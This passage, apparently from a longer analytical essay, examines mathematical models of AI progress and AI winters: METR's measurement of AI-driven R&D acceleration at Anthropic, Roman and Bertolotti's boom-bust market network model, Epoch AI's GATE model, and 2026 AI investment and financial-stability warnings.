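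The speed-up is a harder problem, because growth in the published model can reach only about 1.11 times its early rate. METR's doubling time fell from 196 days over the whole record to 131 days since 2023, which is 1.5 times as fast, and to 89 days since 2024, which is 2.2 times as fast, though the 89-day figure is based on few models. Even the 1.5-fold increase is well above the model's limit, and both ratios understate the speed-up because the 196-day average includes the fast years.

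Software tools are a better candidate for diffusion than reasoning. Marcus credits much of the recent advance to code interpreters, verification programs and the "harnesses" that let a model use them. Those tools matured long before language models became capable, so they had the lead that the equations require. In a fixed network, however, that lead would have been raising the ceiling of language models since 2019, whereas the gains came when developers connected the tools to the models. A network whose links can form over time would handle this case, but the modeller would have to explain why each link formed when it did.

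### AI's contribution to AI research

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. In 2026 this was the most debated reason to expect faster growth, and the diffusion model leaves it out. If that work speeds up progress, a technology's growth rate rises with its level, whereas in the model r is constant.

The most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Their main evidence is a faster rise in scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on interviews and other data,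 METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

In the S-curve forecast by Ge and colleagues, the reasoning curve was four months past its inflection by October 2026, so growth should have been slowing. At Anthropic, growth was instead about twice as fast as before. However, this evidence comes from one company, and the change is much smaller in public models alone. Naam adds that Anthropic started behind the leading developers, so part of its acceleration was catching up.

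Measuring the speed-up is easier than working out how much of it AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess, which Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This can be true alongside METR's finding on training compute, because a company can spend more on staff, experiments and running its own agents without its training runs growing any faster.

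Staff estimates are far higher than the measured effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who use Anthropic's most capable internal model rate themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, research output depends on computing power and labour. If every researcher did the work of twelve and computing power stayed the same, the formula predicts that output would rise about sevenfold. Doubling output would need only 2.4 times as much effective labour. Either the self-reports are too high, which is common in such surveys, or experiments and computing power limit research much more than the formula assumes.

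OpenAI instead measures the contribution by the success rates above and by the use of its agents. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. In response to separate questions, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents for three months. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI says that people remain central to the work.

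To add the feedback to the diffusion model, a modeller could replace the constant r with one that rises with the level:

r · (y/y₀)^c

Here y₀ is the starting level and c is the strength of the feedback. When c is zero, the equation is the published model. With any c above zero and no ceiling, the level would reach infinity in a finite time, so the ceiling determines the whole later course of the curve. METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration within the next 12 months, but said it might be missing important ones and that its view had changed several times as more data came in.

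Outsiders cannot estimate c from METR's published report. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and notes that critics question METR's independence because its access depends on the company's cooperation. The change of slope is public, but that one change could result from feedback, a one-off jump in r or a burst of spending, each of which implies a different curve for 2027.

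## Adding supply, demand and investment

The diffusion model can't represent a burst of spending, because it has no variable for money, or a crash, because its levels never fall. In *Toward a new AI winter*, Roman and Bertolotti extend it to cover both. They first model the market for a single product, with supply, demand and investment, and then put one such market at each point of the diffusion network. They base their warning about a new AI winter on this combined model.

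### The market for one product

The single market has three equations:

dx/dt = b · z − d · x

dy/dt = r · y · (1 − y/u) − α · x · y

dz/dt = α · x · y − c · z

Investment z turns into supply x at rate b, and supply shrinks at rate d when nothing renews it. Demand y follows the logistic equation, so it grows back towards the ceiling u when it is not met. Roman and Bertolotti compare it to hunger, which returns some time after a meal. The term αxy is the rate at which supply meets demand. It lowers demand and attracts the same amount of new investment, much as the iPhone's success drew money into smartphones. Investment fades at rate c.

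The product xy comes from the Lotka-Volterra equations for predators and prey, with supply as the predator and demand as the prey. Here y therefore has to be unmet demand, whereas in the diffusion model it could stand for performance, output or demand. Selling chips does not use up their transistor count, so the new equations cannot describe the processor series.

The published values are r = 0.01, b = 0.025 and c = d = 0.05, with a ceiling of 100. Setting all three rates of change to zero shows where the market can rest. Demand must then equal cd/(bα), which is 0.1/α, and supply and investment follow from it:

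| α | Demand | Supply | Investment | What the market does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Supply dies out |
| 0.002 | 50 | 2.5 | 5 | Settles |
| 0.004 | 25 | 1.9 | 3.8 | Settles |
| 0.005 | 20 | 1.6 | 3.2 | Settles, extremely slowly |
| 0.006 | 17 | 1.4 | 2.8 | Cycles around these values |

Below α = 0.001, sales bring in too little investment to replace lost supply, so supply falls to zero and demand stays at its maximum. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market reaches a steady state. Above about 0.005, any small disturbance grows into a regular cycle, which Roman and Bertolotti interpret as a business cycle. The cycle occurs because investment lags sales and supply lags investment, so supply keeps arriving after demand has been met. Demand stays low until the surplus is gone, then recovers while supply is scarce. Near the 0.005 threshold, one cycle takes about 450 time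 units.

The published baseline, α = 0.005, is only 1.6% below the exact threshold of 0.00508. At the baseline, the swings take about 53,000 time units, or some 120 cycles, to shrink by 63%, so in a shorter replication run they will look like a permanent cycle.

Roman and Bertolotti call α the investment rate and conclude that too much investment destabilises a market. That wording can mislead, because α measures how strongly suppliers and investors respond to demand, not how much money they spend. In the table, steady investment is highest at α = 0.002 and falls as α rises further, because suppliers use up demand before it can recover, as a fishing fleet can deplete a fish stock. A dollar amount therefore can't be substituted for α.

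### Ten markets in a network

In the combined model each of the ten technologies has its own supply, demand, investment and ceiling. The ceilings rise as before, when neighbours are ahead, except that the lead is now a lead in demand. The earlier program needs one new function for the slopes:

```python
def market(x, y, z, u, links, alpha, sigma,
           r=0.01, b=0.025, c=0.05, d=0.05):
    lead = links @ y - links.sum(axis=1) * y   # reading A
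    sales = alpha * x * y
    dx = b * z - d * x
    dy = r * y * (1 - y / u) - sales
    dz = sales - c * z
    du = sigma * np.maximum(lead, 0)
    return dx, dy, dz, du
```

As a quick test, the model can be run with identical starting values. No technology then has a lead, and every ceiling stays at 100. With α = 0.002, all ten markets should settle at the values in the table within about 10,000 time units.

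With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.001, Roman and Bertolotti report that demand overshoots, falls back and settles. When they raised σ to 0.005 and kept α the same, the network went through irregular booms and busts. In their conference abstract, they show a run in which the technologies cycle in step at first and only later become irregular.

They summarise many runs in a map of α against σ. For each pair of values, they take the average demand across the network, subtract its minimum from its maximum, and divide by the maximum. A result of 0 means a steady state, and a result near 1 means large swings. They label the region near 1 chaotic, but this measure cannot distinguish chaos from a large, regular cycle.

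The evidence for chaos comes from a separate test at α = 0.001 and σ = 0.005. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting point grow exponentially, and the Lyapunov exponent measures how fast they grow. Roman and Bertolotti ran the model twice, with starting demand differing by 0.01, and estimated an exponent of about 0.001. At that rate an error grows tenfold every 2,300 time units, or about five cycles of the single market. The chaos is mild, so someone who knew the equations and the present state precisely enough could forecast the next cycle or two.

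Another weakness of the estimate is that the booms in this regime get larger over time, so the distance between two runs can grow simply because everything in them is growing. Measuring the distance relative to the size of the swings would remove that effect, as would repeating the estimate over several stretches of the run.

Roman and Bertolotti add that the chaos is temporary and that demand eventually collapses to zero. Under the equations, however, the collapse cannot be permanent. When demand is close to zero, sales stop, investment and supply shrink at 5% per time unit, and demand then grows back at the rate r. The recovery time depends on how much investment (z) and supply (x) remain after the boom. At α = 0.001, demand that starts far below 100 returns to its starting level after roughly z + 2x time units, or about 700 if z = 500 and x = 100.

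The reported collapse is therefore either a pause that lasts longer than the simulation or a solver error. After a very large boom, with investment of about 75,000, demand would fall below the smallest positive number a computer normally stores, and the program would permanently round it to zero. Tracking the logarithm of demand would avoid this and show whether the model actually produces a final winter.

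### How diffusion sets off the cycles

In the network, α = 0.001 produces booms and busts, even though a single market with that value can barely keep any supply. Roman and Bertolotti report that the threshold is lower in the network but do not work through an example. The numbers here come from putting their published values into their threshold formula.

With those values, the formula puts the start of cycling at α = 0.51 divided by the ceiling. A market with a ceiling of 100 starts to cycle at α = 0.0051, and one with a ceiling of 200 at half that. A market with α = 0.001 starts to cycle when its ceiling reaches about 510. At a ceiling of 200, this market settles with demand at 100, supply at 5 and investment at 10. At a ceiling of 1,000, its resting point still has demand at 100, with supply at 9 and investment at 18, but the market cycles instead of settling there.

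Diffusion can raise a technology's ceiling substantially over time. If its neighbours keep a total lead of 200 over it, a diffusion rate of σ = 0.005 raises the ceiling by 1 per time unit, so it goes from 100 to 510 in 410 time units. At σ = 0.001, the same rise takes 2,050 time units.

The upper limit on the first lift, worked out earlier for the diffusion model, agrees with the two runs that Roman and Bertolotti describe. For a technology that starts at 1 with five neighbours starting at 10, the limit is about 115 when σ = 0.001, so its ceiling cannot pass 215 in the first round. When σ = 0.005, the limit is about 575, so the ceiling could reach 510. The real lift is smaller than the limit, but later overshoots add to it.

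Once the boom-bust cycles begin, they raise the ceilings further. When a market crashes while its neighbours are still booming, it falls behind them and its ceiling rises, and ceilings never fall. This would explain why, in the published runs, ceilings keep growing in the boom-bust regime and each boom is generally larger than the last.

Roman and Bertolotti also tested uneven networks, keeping the number of technologies and the average number of neighbours fixed but giving a few hubs most of the links. Booms and busts began at lower values of α or σ than in more even networks. They suggest that hubs synchronise and amplify local booms. A simpler explanation may be that a technology's ceiling rises with the sum of its neighbours' leads, so a hub with nine neighbours ahead of it passes 510 much sooner than a technology with two.

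Roman and Bertolotti recommend open standards and shared knowledge because, in the diffusion model, stronger diffusion delays stagnation and spreading links evenly makes the network more stable. This advice is harder to reconcile with the combined model, which produces the winters. Open standards would presumably raise σ as well, and in that model a higher σ turns a steady market into a boom-bust one.

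### The comparison with NFT trading

Roman and Bertolotti compare the combined model with only one set of market data, which covers 6.1 million transactions in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain records of who owns a digital item such as a picture. The transactions date from June 2017 to April 2021 and are mostly on the Ethereum and WAX blockchains. Roman and Bertolotti plot the number of transactions for collections such as CryptoKitties and point to sharp collapses and early booms that grow in size, both of which also appear in the simulated curves.

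The model and the NFT data match only in shape, which is very weak evidence for the model. Roman and Bertolotti did not fit any parameters to the data, convert the model's time units into days, or compare the result with a simpler rival, such as one regular cycle with random shocks. They also infer from the resemblance that investment or diffusion rates are high in the NFT market, which assumes that the model is right. An independent estimate of either rate would have let them test the model.

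The comparison may also use the wrong variable. The plot uses transactions to represent demand, but in the equations sales are the demand that supply has just met, αxy, while y is the demand still unmet. During a boom in supply, sales can be high while y is falling fast. Anyone repeating the comparison would do better to plot αxy.

### The analogy with the 1980s

Roman and Bertolotti's other piece of evidence is the AI winter that followed the boom in expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to imitate a specialist. They see four parallels with their models: heavy funding amplified the boom and the bust, research was concentrated in a few firms and laboratories, the field depended on a single approach, and demand followed hype. They acknowledge that the winter also had deeper intellectual causes.

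Two of these parallels imply opposite causes. The concentration of research is meant to illustrate low diffusion, which leads to early stagnation in the diffusion model, but busts in the combined model come from high diffusion. If either low or high diffusion can explain the same winter, the explanation is difficult to test.

*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) gives a history of the expert-systems boom that accounts for some of what the equations are meant to explain. Companies invested about $1 billion a year in expert systems around 1985. The programs were unreliable outside their narrow subject, could not learn, and were expensive to build and maintain. Some companies sold empty software "shells" for customers to fill with their own rules, but customers wanted finished products because collecting the rules was the main expense.

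The specialised computers that ran the software lost their market to cheaper general-purpose workstations with far more customers. In the diffusion model, the workstations' lead would instead have raised the ceiling of the specialised machines.

### What Roman and Bertolotti conclude

Roman and Bertolotti are more cautious in their conclusion than in their title. They write that a new AI winter is "not inevitable but remains structurally plausible", and that its timing and severity are uncertain. They name diminishing returns, architectural limits and a shortage of data as possible triggers, but their equations include none of these. In the model, busts come only from delayed supply and rising ceilings.

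"Structurally plausible" therefore means that the model produces busts for some values of α and σ. Applying this result to AI would require knowing whether the AI industry's values are among them, and nobody has measured those values. The paper doesn't give a probability of a bust, and the model can't produce one.

### A model with investors who look ahead

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, also links investment to technical progress but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Investment goes into computer hardware and into research on better chips and algorithms. Together these determine the amount of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for software efficiency. More effective compute lets AI take over a larger share of work tasks, which raises economic output, and part of that output goes back into AI.

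GATE also has ceilings, but they are physical and fixed. The growth rates of hardware and software efficiency fall in proportion to the logarithmic distance left to the limit. Suppose chips can improve 10,000-fold in total and have already improved 100-fold. GATE halves their growth rate at that point, while the logistic equation would reduce it by only 1%. A separate heat limit, based on 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, caps the world's usable computing power. Because chip factories take around two years to build, the cost of adding hardware rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion.

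The biggest difference is how investment is set. In Roman and Bertolotti's equations it reacts to current sales, whereas in GATE a planner with perfect foresight chooses it to maximise people's consumption over time, so it comes long before any sales. With default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on AI, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) added investors who are unsure how much work AI can automate and firms that capture only part of the value of their research. These changes reduced the initial share from 24% to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho could not explain why real investment was so much lower.

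GATE cannot produce a lasting AI winter, because in the model AI always automates everything in the end, even if investors doubt that it will. It also leaves out prices, interest rates and competition between companies. Like Roman and Bertolotti's models, it still has to be calibrated against real data, which Epoch AI lists as future work. Investors in Roman and Bertolotti's models never look ahead, while GATE's planner is always right to be optimistic. A useful model of an AI bust would need investors who look ahead but can be too optimistic.

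### AI spending in 2026

Actual spending is far below GATE's figure but rising fast. According to Banker's *Технологичните компании ще похарчат 725 млрд. долара за изкуствен интелект през 2026* (2026), Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned in April to spend $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* includes Oracle and puts the five companies' spending at $330 billion in the first half of the year and an expected $469 billion in the second. The year's total would be about $800 billion, roughly two-thirds of 1% of world output. Analysts expected more than $1 trillion in 2027, having raised their forecasts for that year by an average of 183%.

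By November, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, the five companies' latest quarterly spending had reached $230.4 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier and $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. In a Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. The companies' customers were more confident, with none of 180 technology executives at large American companies planning to reduce their AI budget.

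Companies that spend more than they earn are betting on future sales, increasingly with borrowed money, whereas the investment equation assumes that they react to current sales. In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England called the pace of AI investment historically unprecedented and described the profit forecasts behind AI share prices as highly uncertain. The Bank expressed more concern in its next report, on 26 November. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, quote its description of AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and its estimate that the data-centre companies would issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026.

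World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, citing the same report, says those companies owed more than $4 trillion when off-balance-sheet commitments such as leases and guarantees are included. The damage so far was limited. An earlier Reuters version of Milliken and Seers's article says that major share indices had fallen by 4 to 6% in three months, with little effect on other markets.

The Bank's warning is a reason to think a fall in AI investment is more likely, but it does not support the combined model. The Bank is concerned that losses could spread from lender to lender through debt, whereas Roman and Bertolotti's network connects technologies and contains no debt. A crash in 2027 would fit both accounts, so it would not be enough to tell them apart. In the combined model, supply would first have to exceed demand, leaving data centres idle, but in the Bank's account trouble could start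 with a lower forecast of AI revenue while every data centre was still busy.

### When the money stops

"AI winter" can mean that investors leave or that the technology stops improving, and the first can happen without the second. The combined model produces winters of the first kind. Demand and investment crash, but the ceilings, which Roman and Bertolotti describe as the potential for development, keep rising through every bust.

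The 1980s look similar. Funding fell sharply, yet Senator describes continued work on machine learning and ways of representing knowledge, and database companies such as Oracle built rule-based processing into their products. Douglas and Verstyuk's data showed that papers and patents also kept growing through the AI winters. Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, in a slow deflation as people learn what the technology can do, or in a transformation that justifies the investment. He considers the slow deflation the best case, and the combined model's steady regime resembles it, with an overshoot followed by a gentle decline.

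A bust today would probably slow progress more than the last one did, because progress now depends on very large computers. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept getting cheaper at the recent rate, the computing power of the largest training run would still rise by about half each year. If budgets halved in one year, it would fall by about a quarter. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8 to 4 a year, so the effective size of the largest run would double or triple even if budgets halved. This estimate is optimistic, since research on algorithms also needs money and chips.

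The financial historian John Turner, quoted in Mint, uses the term "useful bubble" for overspending that ruins investors but leaves society with railways or internet cables. The computers would not last long, however. In GATE, failures and obsolescence remove about 30% of computer hardware capacity a year, so without new purchases half of it would be gone in a little over two years. Trained models do not wear out this way, and their owners could keep using them.

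In late 2026, the signs of trouble were financial. Fund managers made their biggest monthly cut in technology holdings since 2006, according to PYMNTS, while measures of AI capability were still rising.
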